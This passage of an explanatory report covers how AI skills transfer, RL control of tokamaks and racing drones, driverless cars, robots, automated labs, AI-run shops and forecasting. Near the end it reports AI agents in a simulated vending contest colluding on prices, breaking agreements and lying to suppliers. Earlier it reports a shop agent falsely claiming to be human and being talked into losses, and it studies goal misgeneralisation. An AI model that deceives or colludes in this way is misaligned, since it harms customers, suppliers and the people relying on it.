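Other analyses also find one large factor, though they don't all measure its share the same way. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70 percent, but finds that up to three components are larger than chance would produce. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks. It also finds that scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, are almost unrelated (correlation 0.04).

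A common factor does not show that skill transfers, though. If a developer improved its mathematics, coding and law data separately every year, and no skill carried over between subjects, its old model might score 40 on all three tests and its new one 80. The scores would rise together, and a factor analysis would find a single ability. Zhu's main factor does follow release dates closely. Adjusting for them lowers its share to 59.6 percent, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero. Researchers therefore can't settle the dispute by testing finished models. They have to change the training and see what else improves.

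### Training on one thing and testing on another

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with a program checking the final answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring its responses. A reward model is a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer.

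| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Chat requests | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the coding score by 24 points. Chat training raised it by almost as much, and raised the mathematics score nearly as much as mathematics training did. Both kinds of training therefore probably brought out ability that the model already had from reading text, rather than teaching it a mathematical skill that is also useful in programming. The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, fit this explanation. It started at only 32.9 on the coding test, below the smaller model, and reached 87.2 after mathematics training.

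The gap on open-ended requests was much larger, and it persisted in the 8B model. But an AI judge awards those scores, and they depend heavily on which judge is used. With a different judge, the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the mathematics-trained model's from 29.9 to 8.9, though the chat-trained model still scored higher. The reward model might also avoid the effort of checking, since it can score work that has no right answer. But it rewards what people tend to like, which may not be what works.

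Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models trained with reinforcement learning against versions without that training. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the areas the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. They then trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy in mathematics, one in code and one in less structured fields such as law and finance. Training in mathematics improved performance in code and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training in the less structured fields improved performance in both mathematics and code.

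The two studies may have reached different results because they started with different models. Yin and colleagues' main experiments used models that had only learned to predict text, which left plenty of unused ability for further training to bring out. Hu and colleagues started with models that could already follow basic instructions. Both studies found that training on open-ended tasks helped with checkable tasks more than the reverse, which weakens the case for using mathematics to teach AI open-ended work such as running an office.

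Other experiments give a mixed picture:

- *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science improved after training in other areas, while logic puzzles, simulation and tables improved little. It attributes this to how much of each subject the models had read beforehand.
- *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse.
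- In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training a small model on games improved its algebra by 21.8 percent, even though it remained poor at the games.

These tests mostly ask for a single answer, whereas steering requires a series of actions. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five text-based or simulated environments and tested them in all five. These are the results for the larger of their two models, in percentage points:

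| Trained on | Change there | Average change in the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions by search | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Within one environment, skill carried over well. An agent trained only on easy shopping tasks improved by 60 points on hard ones. In a new environment, where the agent could see and do different things, most of the gain disappeared. The agent trained in the grid world got worse at shopping, and its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

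This is good evidence for Reed's first step, at least for small models, but weaker evidence about the largest systems, which train on far more kinds of task. Xi and colleagues found that training on several environments gave better results overall, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that skills transferred better from environments that give the agent rich information and require complicated planning. A developer could therefore get broader ability by adding many varied environments. That ability would still come from collecting practice, as Reed expects, but the developer wouldn't need a separate environment for every job.

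### When the skill carries over but the aim does not

An agent may also keep its skill in a new setting but use it for the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example, from 2021, uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Lauro Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end.

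Training did not distinguish "get the coin" from "go to the right-hand end", because both earned the same reward. The failure differs from reward hacking because the agent got neither the coin nor the reward.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what determines which goal an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. Finally, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects, in 276 different pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

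The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though they had never had to choose between objects in training. Brown and Young used some of each agent's choices to score the objects, then used the scores to predict the choices they had left out. The predictions were right about which object was more popular in about 90 percent of pairings. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first round often survived the second, even for features that the second round did not reward.

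Brown and Young explain this with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the features of the rewarded object until their sum reaches a target. Suppose that the target is 4, every feature starts at 0, and all features are equally easy to learn:

| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After training on a red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
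| After further training on a red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A red cross is already worth 2 when the second round starts, so red and cross each need to rise by only 1. If the agent is then offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, the diamond is worth more, even though the latest training rewarded crosses. In the real agents, some features were easier to learn than others, and the order of training had a smaller effect than this example suggests. A version of the model that ignored the order predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

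The study used one type of network in simple mazes, so it can't show how large language models form their aims. Unlike the maze agents, those models can read an instruction that states the goal. But developers train them in several stages, and Brown and Young's results are a reason not to assume that the last stage replaces what the earlier ones taught.

Deployment, Reed's remedy, would probably correct missing skill better than a wrong aim. A sales agent rewarded for each sale gets the same reward for misleading a customer as for helping one, until someone complains. An ordinary test of skill would not have revealed the CoinRun agent's aim either, because the agent finished level after level as long as the coin was at the end. The researchers had to move the coin to find out what the agent was pursuing.

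## How well do AI systems control machines in the physical world?

AI systems now control some machines very well, including racing drones, driverless taxis and the magnets of experimental fusion reactors, but each of these systems does only one job. Robots meant to do many jobs in unfamiliar places are much less dependable, although coding agents have recently started to write and test the software that runs robots.

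### Shaping a plasma with magnets

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for nuclear fusion research. It contains a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have broken up into charged particles, and uses magnetic coils to keep the plasma away from the walls. Tall, narrow plasmas keep their heat better, but they tend to drift up or down, and the drift speeds up as it grows. Controlling one is like balancing a stick on a hand, but the corrections must be much faster.

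In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained neural networks to run all 19 coils of TCV, a tokamak in Switzerland. The network reads 92 measurements 10,000 times a second and sets a voltage for each coil. In one test, the plasma's instability had a growth rate of about 1,400 per second, so an uncorrected deviation would grow by about 15 percent between one action and the next, and about a thousandfold in five milliseconds.

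The objective combined several targets, such as the plasma's position, its shape and the electric current flowing through it. Each target got a score from 0 to 1, and the lowest scores had the most influence on the total, so the network couldn't score well by getting the current right but the shape wrong. The researchers trained the network in a simulator that calculates how the plasma responds to the coils. The simulator was slow, so they ran 5,000 copies at once, and training usually took one to three days.

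The researchers narrowed the sim-to-real gap in three ways. They gave the simulator the delays, sensor noise and voltage errors of the real machine. They varied properties that nobody can measure directly during an experiment, such as the plasma's electrical resistance, from one practice run to the next. And they ended a run with a large penalty if the plasma entered a state that the simulator modelled badly, so the network learned to keep the plasma in states that the simulator modelled accurately instead of exploiting the simulator's errors.

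The network then ran the real tokamak without further training. In the main test, its typical error was 0.75 centimetres in shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in current, well within the researchers' aims of 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes. Another network held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds, the full length of the test. Degrave and colleagues think that conventional methods could probably have done this, but with far more work.

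One network's only goal was to keep the plasma's position and current steady. As an instrumental step, it made the plasma rounder, which removes the vertical instability and makes the plasma easier to hold in place.

When the current in a coil changed direction, the power supply sometimes got stuck at zero, so the researchers added a penalty for currents near zero. Some quantities also settled slightly off target. A conventional controller had to start each plasma, and the training gave no guarantee against disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly collapses. Degrave and colleagues recommend a separate protection system for any tokamak that a disruption could damage.

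### Later work on tokamaks

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, addressed some of these weaknesses. They redesigned the reward and gave the network a running total of its past errors so that it could correct small, persistent errors. Shape accuracy improved by up to 65 percent in simulation, and learning a new task took a third of the time or less. New runs on TCV supported the simulated results.

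Other groups have since moved the method to other tokamaks. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a network for DIII-D, a larger tokamak in the United States where 33 of the 114 relevant magnetic sensors were out of use. In each practice run they switched off a random 30 percent or so of the sensors, so the network learned to manage without any particular one. These are its errors when holding a fixed shape, along with those of DIII-D's conventional controller:

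| Where | Controller | Average shape error | Error at the X-point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training simulator | Learned | 4.0 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Independent simulator | Learned | 4.5 cm | 2.8 cm |
| Independent simulator | Conventional | 1.9 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Real tokamak | Learned | 3.4 cm | 6.9 cm |

The overall shape was slightly more accurate on the real machine than in simulation, but the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself, was much further off. Sorokin and colleagues suspect a constant error in the real sensors, which the conventional controller's software already corrects. The conventional controller had the lower shape error in all three of their simulated comparisons, though engineers had tuned it for exactly those conditions. Learned control is attractive mainly because it copes with missing sensors and changing targets, not because it is more precise.

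Starting a plasma and growing it to full size is harder than holding its shape. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do both for EAST, a Chinese tokamak, but so far only in simulation. The network reached the end of the run with the right kind of plasma in 58 percent of 1,024 test cases. Its success rate was 73 percent for the lowest third of target currents and 28 percent for the highest. The researchers believe that some of the targets it missed are physically impossible.

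Other learned models predict problems before they start. Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026) describes PACMAN, a system that combines several such models on DIII-D and usually updates about every 20 milliseconds. One model predicts a "tearing mode", an instability that degrades the plasma, about 200 milliseconds ahead. That leaves time for about ten adjustments, whereas a conventional controller reacts only after the instability has begun. Operators set upper and lower limits on what the controller can do. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), the paper on PACMAN, describes five applications on the real machine.

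### Racing drones against champions

In drone racing, pilots fly small four-propeller aircraft through a series of gates while watching live video from an onboard camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues built a drone called Swift that raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre course (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

Swift's reward increased as it approached the next gate and fell sharply if it crashed. It also got a small reward for keeping the next gate in view, because seeing the gate helps the drone work out its own position. A hundred simulated drones practised at once, and 100 million training steps took 50 minutes on one workstation.

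The simulator didn't capture all the aerodynamic forces on the drone or the errors the drone makes in judging its own position at high speed. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the real drone for about 50 seconds while external cameras tracked it precisely. They measured how far the real flight differed from the simulator's predictions, added those differences to the simulator, and trained the network further. So little flight data was enough because they used it only to correct the simulator.

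Swift won 15 of the 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second. If it and the champions were evenly matched, it would win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the wins alone show that Swift was roughly as good as the champions, but not that it was better. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, although its camera took fewer pictures per second than the pilots' cameras.

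Swift lost ten races, four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It did not take the other drone into account and flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead. Human pilots can often recover from a crash, but Swift was not trained to. It could also fail if the lighting changed. Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* describes a commentary in which the robotics researcher Guido de Croon names wind and less clearly marked gates as further problems.

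De Croon's team later dealt with some of them. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 with a single ordinary camera and a motion sensor. The organisers allowed no external tracking at any stage, so the team could not collect precise data as Kaufmann and colleagues had. The drone reached 100 kilometres an hour and beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. Its best time was 16.56 seconds, compared with 19.14 for the fastest human in the knockout races. But the tournament tested reliability as much as speed. None of the three champions recorded a finishing time against the drone, and the drone did not record one in the final either.

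Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that human pilot Minchan Kim won the next season's final, in January 2026, beating another team's AI drone by five races to four. In the deciding race, the AI drone clipped a gate and could not recover. A researcher on its team said that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the camera and that air disturbed by a nearby drone could make the AI drone lose control. In a separate race between four AI drones, only one completed the course. AI drones had become faster in the two and a half years since Swift, but collisions, lighting and other aircraft still caused them problems.

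### Preparing for a world the simulator gets wrong

MonoRace relied heavily on domain randomisation, which means changing a simulator's settings at random from one practice run to the next. The policy then has to work across the whole range of settings, so it should also work on the real machine if that range includes the real machine's characteristics.

Suppose a cart moving at 20 metres per second has to stop before a wall, braking as late as it safely can. If the simulated brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres. If the real brakes are 20 percent weaker, it needs 31 metres, and a policy that learned to brake at 25 will hit the wall. Training with brakes up to 30 percent weaker or stronger teaches the policy to start at about 36 metres, which is safe but slower than necessary. A policy that can sense how quickly the cart is slowing could start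 at 36 metres and then ease off if the brakes are strong enough.

Swift's designers used the other main approach, measuring the real machine and correcting the simulator. For the cart, a test drive would show that the brakes are weak, and the policy could learn to start braking at 31 metres.

Bahnam and colleagues varied most of their simulator's settings by 40 to 50 percent during training. In the drone's fastest real lap, some measured forces differed from the basic model by more than 30 percent, but the drone still flew steadily. The team's networks also showed the same trade-off as the cart. The most reliable network completed 38 of 43 flights but took at least 23 seconds, while the fastest took less than 17 seconds.

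Domain randomisation doesn't always work. When Kaufmann and colleagues used it to train a comparison policy, the policy could not complete a single lap in their more realistic simulations. Success depends on which errors the simulator varies, and by how much. Even MonoRace's simulator predicted lap times well but crashes poorly, because it left out some of the errors the drone makes when estimating its position from the camera. Varying a simulator's settings may not prepare a policy for what the simulator leaves out.

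### Driverless cars and rare situations

Driverless taxis face less predictable conditions than racing drones, which fly a known course. Waymo, the company with the best-known record, runs more than half a million driverless rides a week. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026).

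This is much stronger evidence of everyday reliability than a few dozen races. But the comparison depends on the human crash rate, which is hard to estimate because nobody logs every mile people drive, many minor crashes never reach the police, and city streets differ from the average road. Waymo also did the analysis itself. 270 million miles is too few to say much about deaths, since American drivers have a little over one fatal crash for every 100 million miles and so would have only about three over that distance.

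An average can also hide poor performance in rare situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets.

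These failures don't contradict the 82 percent figure, which counts only crashes with injuries. Even if the failures did cause such crashes, the figure would barely change. If closures of this kind made up one mile in 10,000, and the cars crashed there at 100 times the ordinary human rate, that would add 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 to a relative crash rate of 0.18. The reduction in crashes would fall from 82 percent to 81.

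Waymo's cars also fail differently from human drivers because they share software. A situation that confuses one car is likely to confuse others, as seems to have happened at the closure. Most people would stop for a line of police cars, and those who didn't would each have their own reasons. A software correction can reach the whole fleet at once, but confusing situations are hard to find before they cause harm, because a simulator can include only those that somebody has recorded or imagined.

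### Robots for many tasks

Most working robots still repeat a single task, such as spraying paint or assembling circuit boards. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million. Humanoid robots are far rarer, but shipments are projected to rise from about 2,500 in 2024 to 82,000 in 2026. Rachman and colleagues describe the more versatile AI robots as still "glitchy".

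Many of these robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug in the sink" and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, so it can recognise a mug. People then operate a robot by remote control, and the network learns to predict the operator's next movement from the images and the instruction.

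Copying people avoids the thousands of years of trial and error that a robot might need if it learned the way AlphaGo Zero did. But the recordings mostly show tasks going well. If a gripper lands two centimetres to the left of a mug, the camera may show a view that no recording included. The robot's next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which can take it even further from familiar views.

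Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, notes that several of these models struggled when objects were in new positions or the instructions changed. Both change in an unfamiliar home, so a video of one successful attempt is weak evidence of how well a robot would do elsewhere.

Robots must be very reliable to do useful work. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99 percent reliability would make 100 mistakes a day. To make only one mistake a day, it would need to be 99.99 percent reliable. Some mistakes would be easy to fix, but a hospital could not accept many that were hard to fix.

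Another obstacle is that no mechanical hand comes close to a human one. Still, Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, says he now expects robots in daily life in five to ten years. Three years ago, he would probably not have expected them in his lifetime.

### Practising inside a learned model

A robot could get more practice in a world model, a network that has learned to predict how the robot's surroundings will change. The AI researcher Yann LeCun says in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that such a model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". MuZero learned a simple world model that predicted what would follow each move in a game. Developers hope to train world models for robots largely on video, so that they don't have to specify the physics of objects such as towels and drawers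 by hand.

This approach has already worked on the DIII-D tokamak. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability* describes a controller that practised inside a model trained on past measurements to estimate how likely a tearing instability is. On the real machine, the controller kept the estimated likelihood below a set limit. That estimate comes from the same kind of model the controller practised in, so the better evidence is that the plasma stayed stable at high performance, which had been difficult with preprogrammed control.

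A kitchen is a harder case because a household model has to cover thousands of objects, while the tokamak model had a fixed set of sensors and one instability to predict. Video also leaves out much of the information a robot needs. For example, a full carton of milk looks the same as an empty one until somebody lifts it. The model may then predict a convincing picture of the carton moving but the wrong force for moving it, and a policy trained in that model would learn the wrong grip.

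### Coding agents that program robots

An AI system can write the program that controls a robot instead of controlling the robot directly. Lorica describes Graph-as-Policy, a system from the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group, in which coding agents assemble a program from existing modules for recognising objects, grasping them and planning movements. The agents run the program in a simulator, find where it fails, and change the module responsible. In one benchmark, the resulting program performed nearly as well as one that robotics experts had put together.

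The agents can also build the simulator. Goldberg's group gave a general-purpose AI model a brief clip of a robot using a sponge to clean ink from a metal bar, along with a physics engine, which calculates how objects move and collide. The model built a simulation of the scene, and agents used it to improve the robot's program before trying the program on the real robot.

In one trial the robot pushed the bar over, because the video was not a reliable guide to the bar's weight. The force needed to topple a bar is proportional to its mass, so a push that a solid bar withstands can knock over a hollow one. Domain randomisation could have helped, because an agent that tried the program on bars of many weights would have favoured a gentler push. The robot could also have nudged the bar first to see how easily it moved.

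Having a coding agent write the program that controls a robot is the most direct way for skill in code to carry over into the physical world. The agent works with files, tests and error messages, as it does in any software project, and the robot's movements depend on modules that engineers have already made reliable. The agent needs no recordings of people doing the task. Tests can miss errors in any software, but they are a weaker check here because a program that passes every test in the simulator may still fail on the robot.

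Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots, had AI agents spend about ten hours analysing 500 events from its machines and developing three possible improvements. The company then tested all three on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two slowed the robots down. The third raised output by 4.2 packages an hour, and Lorica reports that Ambi has installed it on 30 percent of its American fleet.

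The agents produced the ideas in 10 hours, and the company then took 240 hours to find out which one worked. Making the agents ten times faster would cut only 9 hours from the 250-hour process. A better simulator would save more time if it could reject the two bad ideas before they reached a warehouse.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Good simulator | Narrow objective | Fast feedback | Result on real machines |
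| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plasma shape | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Accurate on TCV, with a larger error at one point on DIII-D |
| Racing on a known course | Yes, after correction or with randomisation | Yes | Yes | As fast as champions or faster |
| Racing close to other drones | Partly: collisions and disturbed air are hard to model | Yes | Yes | Frequent crashes |
| City driving | Partly | Fairly: reach the destination safely and legally | Yes for ordinary driving | 82 percent fewer injury crashes |
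| Freeway closures | No: too rare and varied | Less so: the usual route is forbidden | Only after a failure | Barred from California's freeways |
| Package sorting, with coding agents | Partly | Yes | Days for each set of changes | One of three changes helped |
| Housework in unfamiliar homes | No | No: each task has its own standard | Yes for a grasp, slow for damage | Unreliable |

The quality of the simulator seems to matter most. Drones racing alone and drones racing against others have the same objective and equally fast feedback, but their results differ because the simulators leave out much of what other drones do. City driving shows that extensive real-world experience can partly make up for an incomplete simulator, at least in common situations.

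The comparison is biased, though, because researchers chose plasma control and drone racing partly for being possible to simulate and score. These cases can't show how well the same methods would do on tasks that researchers didn't choose. Each network was also specialized for its task. Swift could not control a plasma, and Kaufmann and colleagues built its simulator using flight data from the race track. These successes therefore give little support to the idea that one general ability to reach objectives has spread from games to machines.

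The coding agents are better evidence for that idea, because general-purpose models that write other software can now write useful robot programs too. So far, they have done so for bounded industrial tasks, where they built on experts' modules and people decided which changes to keep.

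## Can AI systems get results through laboratories, businesses and people?

An AI system can change the physical world without a body if people, firms or instruments act on what it writes. A technician can mix the chemicals it lists, a wholesaler can deliver what it orders, and a reader can donate money because of its argument. Working through people avoids most of the trouble robots have in unfamiliar kitchens, since people do the seeing and handling.

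Human involvement makes it harder to tell who steered the outcome. If an AI system runs a shop and the shop makes a profit, the system may have found a good plan, or people may have given it a plan and helped when things went wrong. We need to ask who chose the goal, who chose the steps and who corrected the mistakes.

### Choosing experiments

In a closed-loop laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, machines or technicians carry it out, and the program uses the result to choose the next one. The program has to learn a lot from each experiment because a chemist may be able to run only fifty reactions, whereas a Go program can play millions of practice games.

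A common method is Bayesian optimisation. The program fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives every untried recipe an expected yield and a margin of uncertainty. Suppose recipe A is expected to yield 80 percent, give or take 2, and recipe B 70 percent, give or take 15. One simple rule adds the margin to the expected yield, which gives 82 for A and 85 for B, so the laboratory tries B. AlphaGo Zero's bonus for rarely visited moves also encourages the program to try less explored options.

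Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as a Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, compared this method with people. They measured the yield of one reaction under all 1,728 combinations of certain ingredients, temperatures and concentrations. Fifty chemists and engineers then played a game in which they picked five combinations at a time and saw their yields. The people made better first choices, because they knew some chemistry and the program started at random. By the third batch the program had overtaken them on average, and its results varied less. But the program only chose what to try next from a fixed list, after the researchers had chosen the reaction, the ingredients and the measure of success.

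Language models can do more of the planning. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues gave a system of AI agents the name of a disease that commonly causes blindness, dry macular degeneration. The agents read the literature, proposed that helping certain eye cells clear debris might slow the disease, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the tests and the agents analysed the results. A second round pointed to ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. The AI system chose most of the steps, but the drug has been shown to work only on cells in a dish, and no team of people attempted the same task for comparison.

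OpenAI's *GPT-5 Lowers the Cost of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis* (2026) describes a larger project with more automation. GPT-5 designed mixtures that make proteins outside living cells, and a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The cost of making one test protein fell to about $422 per gram, 40 percent below the best earlier result. People chose the protein and the target, handled the ingredients and improved the procedure. The 40 percent figure compares the project with an earlier record rather than with chemists who could also order 36,000 tests, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices.

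Laboratory results also need checking, and the check can fail. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An Autonomous Laboratory for the Accelerated Synthesis of Novel Materials*, reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They concluded that none of the materials was new, mostly because the automated analysis had misidentified them. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as planned, but the automated analysis was a much less reliable check than a proof checker.

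Testing ideas is also slower than coming up with them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory had ten ideas a month and tested them all. If AI doubles the ideas to 20 but raises the tests only to 12, the backlog grows by eight a month. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking, as it did at Ambi Robotics.

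### Running a shop

A shop is harder to steer than a chemical reaction because its customers and suppliers have their own aims. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco lunchroom that its model Claude ran with help from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Willison's post, also called *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions given to the agent, nicknamed Claudius. It was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, prices and suppliers itself.

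In the first phase, Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items but lost money. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius."

The second phase used newer versions of Claude and better tools, including customer records and a display of what each item had cost. Claudius became reliable at ordinary sales, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The company thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure that required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The quoted prices were higher and the waits longer, but both were more realistic.

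Anthropic also added an AI manager, "Seymour Cash", to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. The manager and the shopkeeper ran on the same model, so they shared many blind spots, as KataGo's search and network do.

Claudius still did badly when people tried to trick it or a situation was unusual:

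- It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.
- When a staff member reported shoplifting, it tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.
- It accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive.

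People also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved every purchase. The second phase is therefore good evidence that an agent can handle everyday trade within a plan that people designed and supervised, but weak evidence that it could run the business alone.

Andon Labs had already put more vending machines in other offices. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven real machines, with AI agents making all the business decisions. The agents can pay Andon Labs to restock them, which resembles, on a small scale, the person shut in a room who hires others to build a house. Andon Labs has since opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems seen in Andon Labs' projects.

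### Simulated shops and broken deals

The company also runs a simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, in which an agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. The score is the average of five such years. The simulation's second version added dishonest suppliers and delivery problems to make the test more realistic.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Project Vend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | Simulated | Office staff, and later journalists |
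| Repetition | Five separate years per model | One continuous history |
| Physical work | Simulated | People do it |
| Main dangers | Those the designers included | Whatever customers thought of |

In July 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing vending businesses on the same simulated street and let them email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

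A seller makes the most money by breaking such a deal while its rival keeps it, at least at first. Suppose two vending machines sell drinks that cost them $1 each, and 100 customers each buy one. If both machines charge $3 and split the customers evenly, each makes $100. If one cuts its price to $2.50 and every customer switches to it, it makes $150 and the other makes nothing. Once both charge $2.50, they split the customers again and each makes $75.

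The contest's organizers supplied the goal and the email accounts, but the agents worked out the price deals and the deception. The reward-hacking tests found similar instrumental steps, though those targeted scoring code rather than rivals. In a real market, the price deals could lead to prosecution for price-fixing, and suppliers might stop dealing with a known liar. A high balance in the simulator is therefore a doubtful sign of success in a real shop, especially if Reed is right that nobody can simulate a market.

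The model running the real shop lost money by being kind to customers, while the one running the best simulated shop made money by lying. This may be because newer models bargain harder, or because models treat software rivals differently from people who chat with them at work. Running Opus 5 in an office shop and an older model in the simulated contest would help separate these explanations.

### Forecasting events

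An agent that wants a particular outcome in a market or a political dispute needs to predict how people will behave. AI systems have become very good at this kind of forecasting. The Metaculus Cup is an online contest in which people and programs give probabilities for real events. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places on 20 August, including first. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September. No AI system had won before.

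A contest with many entrants rewards luck as well as skill, so direct comparisons between fixed teams are more informative. Metaculus runs one between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Metaculus used 297 scored questions for the bots in its spring 2026 tournament. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

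| Season | Bot team's score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as this summer's would appear about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The choice of bots matters a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.1.

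The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using different questions. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, arguing that AI systems tied to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, and the large leads it cites for Metaculus's professionals had almost vanished by spring 2026. Its experience with clients also conflicts with the benchmarks, though it calls this a small sample.

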